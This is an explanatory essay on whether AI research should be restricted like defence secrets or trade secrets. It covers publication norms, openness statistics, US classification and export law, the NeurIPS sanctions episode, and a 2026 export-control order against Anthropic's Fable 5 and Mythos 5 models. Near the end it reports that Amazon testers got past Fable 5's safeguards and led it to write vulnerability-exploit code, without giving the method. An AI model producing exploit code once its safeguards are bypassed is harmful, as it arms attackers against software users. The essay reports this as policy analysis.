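# Should AI Research Be Treated as Sensitive? Open Publication, Skilled People and the Comparison with Defence Secrets and Intellectual Property

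## How AI research is published and what calling it sensitive would mean

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly public. University and company scientists who find a better way to train or test an AI model usually post their work free online and present it at a conference, often with competitors in the audience. Weapons laboratories do not share their research this way, and few manufacturers would explain their best process to a rival. As AI systems have become more capable and valuable, governments and companies have begun to ask whether they should treat some of this research as *sensitive*, which means restricting its spread, by law or by choice, because of what others could do with it.

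Some people commonly argue that AI research should not be treated as sensitive. They point to the field's *publication norm*, the expectation researchers share about what they make public, when, and in how much detail. They also argue that skilled people are much scarcer than information. Both points are hard to judge as stated, because "AI research" covers several different things, and some are much more public than others.

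### The layers of a result

Suppose that a team at an AI company finds a change in the training procedure that lets a language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text) reach the same quality on half the computing power. At first the finding exists only as notes, some altered code and the records of a few dozen trial runs, many of them failures. If the company lets the team publish, outsiders usually meet the result first as a preprint, a paper that its authors put on a public server before any referee has judged it. Some months later a conference may accept a revised version. (In AI the leading conferences carry the weight that journals carry in most sciences.)

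The paper explains the idea and reports how well it worked. The team may also release the code, so that others can run the method instead of rebuilding it from a description, and the dataset, which contains the examples the model learned from. It may release the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model while knowing almost nothing about how it was made. The remaining part is *training know-how*, the unpublished methods, settings and lessons from failed experiments that make training work or make it cheaper. Some of this is recorded in internal documents, and some is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Tacit knowledge spreads when experienced staff work alongside others or take a job somewhere else.

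A developer can publish one of these layers and withhold the next. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, treats papers and data as less dangerous to share than code, because a reader can rarely build a working program from the paper alone. Results depend on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training, and on differences between machines, and a reader who gets these wrong may never reproduce the published figure. The essay also suggests that a developer could publish the objective function, which specifies what a system optimises for, and withhold the code that does the optimising. The public could then check the system's objective without getting the code needed to pursue it.

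It has since become common for companies to release a model's weights but not its training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. As the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out, weights alone do not give people the access they need to study and modify a system. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), calls a model "open" if the public can get its weights and a company "transparent" if it discloses a significant amount about its practices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, release popular *open-weight models* (models whose weights anyone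 can download) but are not very transparent.

All of these layers hold technical information, which Krakovna distinguishes from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts and timelines, and the membership of its ethics board. She reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that openness about strategy is probably beneficial in both the short and the long run, while openness about technique helps at first but can do harm later by intensifying the race between developers. A company can disclose either kind of information without the other, for example by publishing dozens of papers while keeping its training plans secret. Some announcements do not fit neatly into either category. A developer that demonstrates a new capability reveals no method, but it shows competitors that the capability is achievable.

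### Where the open norm came from

In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up the preprint server now called arXiv, so that physicists could read one another's papers without waiting for journals to publish them. He did this at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, which suggests that the same institution can do both open and secret research. arXiv added a computer science section in 1998.

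AI researchers most often recall an episode from 2001, when forty editors and board members of *Machine Learning*, then a leading journal in the field, resigned in a public letter. They objected that its publisher, Kluwer, charged subscription prices that kept many readers from the papers. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Leslie Kaelbling had founded the year before and which put every article online for free. The dispute was about who should pay to read, and nobody in it was weighing whether a machine learning paper could help someone do harm. The norm of open publication therefore reflects a strong view about paywalls rather than a considered judgement that AI results are harmless, because hardly anyone in 2001 had reason to make that judgement.

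Companies that hired these researchers largely adopted their publishing habits. In June 2017 eight authors, most of them at Google, posted the preprint *Attention Is All You Need* and released code with it. The paper described the transformer, a neural network design that compares every word in a passage directly with every other word instead of working through them in order. Nearly all of today's large language models, including those of Google's competitors, are based on it. An advocate of openness can cite the case to show how much a field gains when a company publishes, while a Google shareholder might use it to argue that publishing helps competitors too much.

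The larger companies have since become less open about their research. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 did not explain how the model was built. Google DeepMind later began to delay some of its papers.

### Papers have become more open and products less so

The largest count of papers is in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to read the 56,800 papers in the main programmes of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, and checked its work by hand on a random sample of 160. Among the papers that report experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The conferences also grew tenfold, so by these figures the number of papers with both open code and open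 data rose from about 120 to about 7,200.

Researchers seem to have increased their sharing largely of their own accord. It was already rising when the conferences began introducing checklists in 2019 that ask authors about code, data and experimental details. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in seven kinds of documentation at five conferences before and after the checklists. Only 15 of the 35 trends were steeper afterwards, which is no better than chance.

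Coakley and colleagues define openness generously, though. A paper has "open code" if it mentions a link, even a broken one, and "open data" if it uses a well-known public dataset, which is a much smaller step than releasing one's own. In an earlier study they cite, Collberg and Proebsting could run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that shared it. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they take the underlying success rates from 22 attempted replications, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

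Coakley and colleagues find that the share of papers at these conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since, though they show this as a curve and give no percentages. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a narrower measure. They searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten conferences for industry funding and found it in 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, since a company's own employees may have no grant to acknowledge. The two-point drop is also weak evidence of a decline, and the series ends just as the commercial boom in language models began.

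The industry papers that do appear are well documented, and since 2018 they have supplied more of the details on the list than academic papers have. Coakley and colleagues suggest that what companies still submit may be essentially academic research, with code that no longer offers a competitive edge. If so, the conference figures could rise without anyone becoming more open. For example, if 50 of 100 projects share their code and companies stop submitting 20 of the other 50, the rate rises from 50% to about 63% (50 out of 80). Such withdrawals cannot explain a rise from 11% to 64% in a field that grew tenfold, but we cannot tell from a count of published papers how much work companies have decided not to publish.

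The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about their flagship foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products rely). Its 100 indicators include the sources of training data and the water used in training, and a few concern strategy, such as the roadmap for future models and the organisation chart. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of just over 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

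The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable. The December 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the team made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32, while the other nine companies averaged about 49. The 2024 score was high partly because the team asked companies to submit reports for the first time that year, and companies could gain points by publishing new information in them.

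Even so, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Among the companies the team approached, the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. IBM, however, scored 95 under the stricter rules, the highest score in the index's history, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list if it wants to.

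A simpler count also suggests that developers are sharing less. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the training code and 4 with open-source training code, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal. Customers can use 45 of the 95 only through an interface to the developer's servers, without receiving a copy of the model. The chapter also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. These three are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable models of their time. The research organisation Epoch AI selected the 95 models, so the list is not a census. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives higher counts for the United States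 and China, so the total may have changed.

People who propose calling AI research sensitive are usually thinking of the leading models, which are on average more closed than they were five years ago. Those who reply that the field is open are usually thinking of the papers, and the average AI paper is more open than it was ten years ago.

### Three kinds of restriction

The comparison with defence secrets and company property brings in three legal treatments, and they do quite different things.

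When a government *classifies* information, only people it has cleared may legally see it. A researcher who works on a classified result may not publish it or discuss it with colleagues who lack clearance.

*Export control* requires a licence to send goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign persons. Under American law, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national in the same laboratory also counts as an export (a *deemed export*) and can require a licence.

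A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue people who steal it or break a promise of confidence, but not a rival who works out the same thing independently.

A government can use classification and export control to restrict publication even when researchers want to publish, whereas the owner of a trade secret can publish it whenever that seems better for business. Someone could therefore accept that frontier developers are entitled to keep secrets and still think it a mistake for a government to impose secrecy on them.

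### The two arguments, step by step

The case against special treatment combines two arguments that people often run together. The *openness argument* goes like this:

1. A restriction on information is worth its costs only if it keeps the information from people who would otherwise get it.
2. AI researchers publish most of what they find, and have done so for decades.
3. So anyone whom a government or a company might want to stop already has most of what matters, or soon will.
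4. Restrictions have real costs, because they slow research down and cut researchers off from one another's criticism.
5. Therefore governments should not handle AI research like classified defence work, and companies should not guard it like property.

The *talent argument* does not need so much to be public already:

1. To build an advanced AI system, an organisation needs information about how to do it and people who can put that information to use.
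2. The information is fairly easy to come by. The people are few, because much of their skill is tacit.
3. When one necessary input is plentiful and another is scarce, the scarce one limits what the organisation can build.
4. Therefore guarding information achieves little, and whoever wants to stay ahead should concentrate on attracting and keeping people.

Both arguments leave out computing power, a third input that is neither information nor skill. The openness argument has a more serious problem between its second and third steps. "The field is open" describes the field as a whole, but secrecy rules apply to single items, such as a set of weights, a training recipe or a list of failed runs. Most of the field can be public while the few items a rival most wants are not. The figures above fit this pattern rather well, since thousands of papers share their code but nobody outside has seen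 the training code for 80 leading models.

Keeping one part of AI research secret while publishing the rest is like hiding one digit of a six-digit combination lock. The lock still holds, but a thief has only ten combinations to try instead of a million. Revealing the other digits makes the last one more valuable and also easier to guess. For a training method, guessing means running the experiments by which a rival would find it independently, and the cost of those experiments varies enormously between methods. The comparison doesn't apply to weights, because no one can guess them. A rival has to either copy the file or pay to train its own model.

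The second step of the talent argument has a similar gap, because it assumes that information and people are separate inputs. Some engineers are scarce because they have good judgement, but others are scarce because they remember what their last employer tried and never published. A company that hires one of the latter acquires information as well as talent. The argument is also weaker for model weights. Training a frontier model takes rare skill, but running a copy takes far less, so a shortage of experts offers little protection once the weights have got out.

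## The case for treating AI research as open science

People who want AI research to stay open usually argue that secrecy comes too late. They usually also argue that publication improves the research and trains the people who do it, so a country that restricted it would weaken itself along with its rivals. Americans developed this second argument in detail during the Cold War, when officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American science. Its classic statement is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), often called the Corson report after the panel's chair, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy.

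### What publication does for a field

The National Academies panel argued that only open review by the world's best experts can keep logical errors and wrong turns out of research. In machine learning, though, a reader often cannot find the mistake in the text of a paper. If a model does well on an exam because some of the questions were in its training data, the paper can report the score honestly and a referee will have nothing to object to. Someone who has the training data can search it for the questions and find the problem. The value of outside review therefore depends on which parts of a result the developer releases.

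Open publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes about a model's dangers. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that the company had let a few journalists try it but had published only a bullet-point list of risks. Independent researchers could not study those risks or look for remedies, while powerful organisations could build a similar model anyway.

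Publication spares researchers from repeating work that others have already done. A group that needs a language model for a study of translation, for example, can download one instead of paying to train it. EFF pointed to BERT, a language model that other researchers were already using in a great deal of new work less than six months after Google released it in full. The Corson panel credited the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s with America's later superiority in electronics and computing. Neither example shows how much slower progress would have been under secrecy, but BERT is the better evidence because anyone who downloads a trained model plainly avoids the cost of training it. The saving is incomplete, however, because papers seldom describe failed experiments, so other groups repeat them.

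Students learn from the same material. American universities combine research with teaching, so the panel expected restrictions on research to harm the next generation of scientists too. For its December 2026 meeting, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026), a leading AI conference, invited people to teach technical ideas that underlie many of the past year's papers. They must supply code, demonstrations or short videos, which the organisers will put in a free public repository.

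If skilled people are the scarce input, an open literature helps train more of them, and a government that closed it would shrink its own supply of experts. The panel recognised this in 1982, when it warned that a shortage of scientists and engineers could determine how fast American technology advanced. An open literature also helps train a rival's students.

Small groups and poorer countries have the most to gain from open publication, because they have the fewest resources to rediscover what others know. EFF worried that AI research was already concentrating in laboratories with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and thought that an open culture put social pressure on those laboratories to share. NeurIPS lists people at VinUniversity in Vietnam and AIMS South Africa, a mathematics institute, among its 2026 organisers, which is modest evidence that poorer countries take part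 in the field. But free papers do not make computing power cheaper.

Ideas also flow back to the countries that shared them. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers came up with the network design behind today's models, and that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed other industry practices.

### Why companies with secrets to keep let researchers publish

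A company can legally keep its methods secret, and Apple traditionally did. In November 2016 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI director, told Business Insider (2016) that secrecy could make it harder for Apple to hire the best people. He said Facebook's AI laboratory required its researchers to publish because "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact". He argued that an employer that forbade publishing would ruin a researcher's career.

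LeCun had an interest in saying so because he was competing with Apple for staff, but Apple evidently reached a similar conclusion. In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, announced at NeurIPS that the company would start to publish. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016), he said the aim was to attract and retain talent. The first paper came out before the end of the month.

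*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) estimates how much this preference is worth in salary. Stern compared job offers made to the same person rather than the salaries of different scientists, because employers that allow publication also tend to hire the ablest people, who would earn more anywhere. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent posts, and asked about the salary and conditions of each offer. He analysed the 166 offers made to the 66 people who had received at least two offers of research jobs.

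Jobs that allowed publication paid about the same as other jobs across the whole sample, but about 25% less when the comparison was between offers to the same biologist. In theory, allowing publication could also raise pay, because a firm whose scientists take part in open science hears of discoveries earlier and might share the profit with them. Stern concluded that the scientists' taste for publishing outweighed this effect.

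The estimate is rough. More than 90% of the offers allowed publication, so the comparison depends on the few that did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount became smaller and only marginally significant. He also warned that biologists with doctorates may be an extreme case. AI researchers in 2026 may value publication quite differently.

Even if the figure carries over, it supports the case for openness less than it first appears to. A company with little to lose from publishing would allow it, because permission costs less than higher salaries. But a firm that wants secrecy can pay $60,000 where its rival pays $45,000, and a company whose methods are worth billions may find the extra third worth paying. Scarce talent leads to openness only while researchers value publishing more than whatever a secretive employer offers instead.

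The best-known business version of the talent argument appeared in the same months, in a Harvard Business Review article for executives, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). Andrew Ng had founded Google's Brain team and was running an AI group of some 1,200 people at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He called the AI community "remarkably open" and concluded that the scarce resources were data and talent. He thought many leading teams could reproduce one another's software within one or two years, but that getting somebody else's data was exceedingly difficult. He considered talent scarce because a business could not simply download open-source software and apply it, but needed someone to adapt it to the company's own data and circumstances.

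Only half of this supports the talent argument. Data is information, and Ng recommended it to executives as a barrier because competitors cannot get it, which is a reason to guard it. His estimate for software can also support either side, since a lead of one or two years may be too short to build a business on but long enough to matter to a defence ministry.

### Classify it or leave it unrestricted

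A good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, much of it relevant to weapons, but the Corson panel found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of this. Nobody could show the panel a documented case in which open communication directly caused any of the damaging losses it examined. The Soviets gained more through equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and goods from third countries.

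The panel recommended that the government leave university research unrestricted, whether basic or applied, unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
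- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If we replace the Soviet Union with China, much of today's AI research meets the first two conditions, and people disagree about the third. Most published work doesn't meet the fourth, because Chinese laboratories are also a source of it. A training method that one American company has found and kept secret might meet all four, although the panel wrote its test for universities.

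Two parts of the report apply less well to AI. The panel doubted that the Soviets could use new science quickly, partly because their weapons designers were conservative and worked in isolation from their researchers. An AI company that reads a useful paper does not face these obstacles. The panel was also much more worried about know-how than about published findings. It wrote that scientific concepts have little practical use without the manufacturing "recipe", which people learn through long hands-on work, and it thought that protecting this know-how could at times matter as much as protecting military systems themselves. AI developers have similar know-how about training models.

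For research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel proposed milder limits, such as giving a federal agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. President Reagan's administration chose a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The products of federally funded fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the agency had to classify the work, with no vague intermediate category that left scientists guessing what they could say. The agency was supposed to decide whether to classify the work before it awarded the grant.

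Scientists had fought for NSDD-189, and *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 opinion piece, welcomed it as a milestone. But the directive allowed other restrictions where a statute provided for them, and export control rests on statute. It applied only to federally funded work at universities and laboratories. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, in contrast to proprietary research and industrial development. It therefore does not protect a frontier developer that funds its own work and keeps the results private.

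### What the export rules leave free

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on most goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules include a *fundamental research exclusion*, set out in the section headed “‘Technology’ or ‘software’ that arises during, or results from, fundamental research”. Results are exempt from export control if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restriction on doing so. A companion exclusion covers information that is already public. This exclusion, as given in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, counts posting on an open website as publication and also covers manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of open conferences.

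Suppose a university group discovers the imaginary training method from earlier, which halves the computing power a language model needs, and plans to publish it. The group can explain its results to a foreign doctoral student without making a deemed export. It can also send the manuscript to a co-author in Beijing and put the code online without a licence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the research counts as fundamental even if no journal accepts the paper. A sponsor may check the manuscript for confidential information it supplied, but the group loses the exclusion if it gives the sponsor a veto over the results themselves.

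If a company finds the same method and decides to keep it proprietary, the method becomes subject to the export rules, as do any model weights the company keeps private. Whether a particular transfer needs a licence depends on other parts of the rules. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that specifically controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm Akin Gump noted that the rule left out models whose weights were freely available to the public.

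The publisher's decision to release a result usually settles whether it is controlled, so officials seldom have to judge how dangerous a published result is. Oddly, this means a company can free its weights from control by giving them to everyone, including the governments the control was meant to exclude. Advocates of openness can answer that a licence requirement is pointless once everybody has a copy. That is a good reason not to regulate what is already public, but it is not a reason to publish.

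### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference, apparently by accident, announced a broad restriction on who could take part. They published a handbook that linked to a large US government database of sanctioned entities, and said that the conference's foundation, which is in California, had to comply with US law. NeurIPS had previously barred only those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters, the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The new rule would have barred many more institutions, including the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Chinese technology company Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference. The Wire China reported that the rule also seemed to cover their collaborators, so a university scientist could have been unable to publish a paper there because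 of one co-author.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by urging researchers to stop submitting papers and providing services to NeurIPS, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. Reuters reported that CAST would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying work in its funding programmes.

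Later that day NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised. The organisers said they had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They said the corrected policy matched those of ACM and IEEE, two large professional societies in computing and engineering.

The damage continued after the rule ended. CAST kept its decision about NeurIPS papers, and some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. One who had done this job before told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers at home. Chinese scientific bodies also began asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those meetings more competitive.

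The Chinese societies had leverage because NeurIPS needs Chinese papers. By one count cited in The Wire China, China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. Of the 40,000 articles ACM published that year, 40% had a corresponding author in China. An American institution that excludes a large share of these researchers loses papers and reviewers. Because the field has several centres, the people it excludes can publish elsewhere, and they can still read whatever everyone else posts online.

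The episode is less informative about what a determined government could do. By the organisers' account, American law never required the wider ban, so nobody learned whether NeurIPS would have resisted a law that did. It probably could not have, however damaging the boycott. The most lasting restriction came from CAST, which shows that any large centre can discourage its own researchers from taking part. The centres may also be growing less dependent on each other. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration between Chinese and American AI researchers peaked in 2019. If the decline continues, each side will have less to lose by excluding the other.

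### Basic science and finished systems

A critic could accept nearly all of this and reply that it concerns basic science. Outsiders need papers to check ideas and train students, but they less clearly need the weights of a highly capable commercial model. NSDD-189 itself separates fundamental research from industrial development and production. On this view, publishing a frontier model is like giving away a finished aircraft, which the value of open aerodynamics research does not justify.

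Advocates of openness answer that machine learning has no clear point where research stops and production starts, because the large models that companies build as products are also what scientists study to learn how large models behave. BERT was a finished system that other researchers used in their own work. When a company trains a model to sell, the same run may test the scientific hypothesis that a method still works at a larger scale. The Corson panel expected a similar problem with integrated circuits, where campus research could merge directly into manufacturing technique.

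This answer counts against any rule that sorts AI research into basic and applied. Regulators could still treat some material differently, based on how much skill a person needs to turn it into something harmful. American rules already do this for guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps export controls on a file posted online if a 3D printer or machine tool can use it directly to make a firearm, but it does not control an ordinary published article about gun design. By the same reasoning, the weights of a dangerous model would resemble the printer file, and a paper on training methods would resemble the article.

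EFF's 2019 proposal also allowed for options between secrecy and full release. EFF wanted the research community to agree on how to make release decisions, and asked OpenAI to at least give academic researchers access to the full model. Academics could then have looked for errors and tested the claimed dangers while far fewer people held the weights. Students and small groups without university backing would have gained much less, and the case for releasing finished systems to everyone depends largely on how much one values their access.

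## The case for treating frontier AI research as a national security matter

People who regard frontier AI as a national security matter worry about what a few American developers know and have not published, and seldom about the average conference paper. They believe that the most capable models are militarily significant and that a rival state, by which they usually mean China, could use them soon after getting them. They also believe that some of the know-how behind the models is brief enough for someone to pass to an outsider in a conversation.

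Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these claims in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought companies could plausibly build AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that a country with a clear lead in such systems would gain a decisive military advantage. He also thought the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought, and predicted that without much stricter protection they would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right, because the theft of a method may leave no public trace.

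The imaginary training method from earlier, which halves the computing power a model needs, shows why a short secret can matter to a defence ministry. An engineer could explain such a method in one conversation, and a company that heard it could then do with 50,000 chips what used to take 100,000. A Chinese developer would in effect double its supply of the advanced chips that the United States restricts. Model weights are harder to steal than a method an engineer can remember, because they fill very large files and a developer can limit how much data leaves its network. Some methods are harder to pass on, though, because they work only for people with a good deal of unwritten skill.

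The best public evidence for frontier AI's military importance comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Claude Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but a government that believes the claim has good reason to ask who else can use the model.

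AFP reported on 30 June 2026 that CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison is weak in one respect, because someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can track, whereas someone who steals a model needs only computers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* likens AI to malware instead, because both are hard to contain and easy to adapt. These traits make theft more damaging but also harder to prevent, so the malware comparison doesn't clearly favour either side.

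Those who share the worry disagree about what to guard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists, much as states guard the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. They rely mainly on deterrence between great powers, with each state knowing that the others could sabotage an AI project that threatened them. They oppose a secret American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would probably notice it and might retaliate. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a developer's weights and describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable intelligence services. Only Aschenbrenner makes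 unpublished methods a main concern, and none of these works asks the government to classify the ordinary AI literature.

### What American law can already restrict

Suppose a private laboratory in California discovers a method that halves computing costs. It paid for all the work itself and has told nobody. American officials have four main legal tools for keeping technical information from spreading, and most would not work on this laboratory.

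President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, lets an official classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had somebody produce it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Basic research with no clear relation to national security cannot be classified. The Californian method does not meet the first condition. Officials could have classified it if the laboratory had developed it under a Defense Department contract. As it is, they could classify the results of their own tests on the laboratory's models, because the government produced those results, but not the method itself.

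The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it, information in this category is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who used no government money or documents. Lawyers call such information *born secret*. Courts have never settled how far the rule is constitutional, since the government's best-known attempt to enforce it against a publisher, in 1979, ended without a final ruling.

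A training method for language models falls outside this definition, however dangerous the resulting models are. If one of those models produced a bomb design, the design could be Restricted Data, but the method would not be. Congress would need to pass a new law to create a "born secret" category for AI, and it would have trouble defining what belonged in it. Bomb designs have few civilian uses, but a method that makes a model better at breaking into computers may also make it better at translation.

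Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies the patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, according to patent office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. The Act covers private inventors who took no government money, but the government normally learns of an invention only when somebody applies for a patent. A laboratory that wants to keep its method secret has little reason to apply, because a patent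 discloses the invention.

Export control is the tool that could apply to the unpublished method today, regardless of who paid for the research. The rules cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system, has no general entry for AI training methods on its control list, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously send without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards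 a public rule.

If the Californian laboratory received a valid letter about its method, one of its engineers would need a licence to explain it to a French colleague at the next desk, because that would be a deemed export to France. The engineer could still explain it to an American or a foreigner with permanent residence. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research would make publication harder to stop, so export control works best on secrets the company wants to keep anyway.

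The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, mostly concerned chips, but it also added closed models' weights to the control list as entry 4E091. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule on chips took effect and formally removed it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

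### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the government used export controls against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks.

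Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

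The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. That evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's view that a tester had found a handful of minor flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight could write the same demonstration, including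 its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If those tests are right, the order did not keep this piece of code from anyone. However, the tests came from the company under restriction, and they do not rule out that someone could have found a wider bypass. The government has not published its own evaluation, though Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

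Critics also argued that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not far enough ahead of other models for the order to achieve much. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cited a simulated cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and Mythos Preview was an earlier version than the restricted one, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only one company had a model this capable of cyberattacks.

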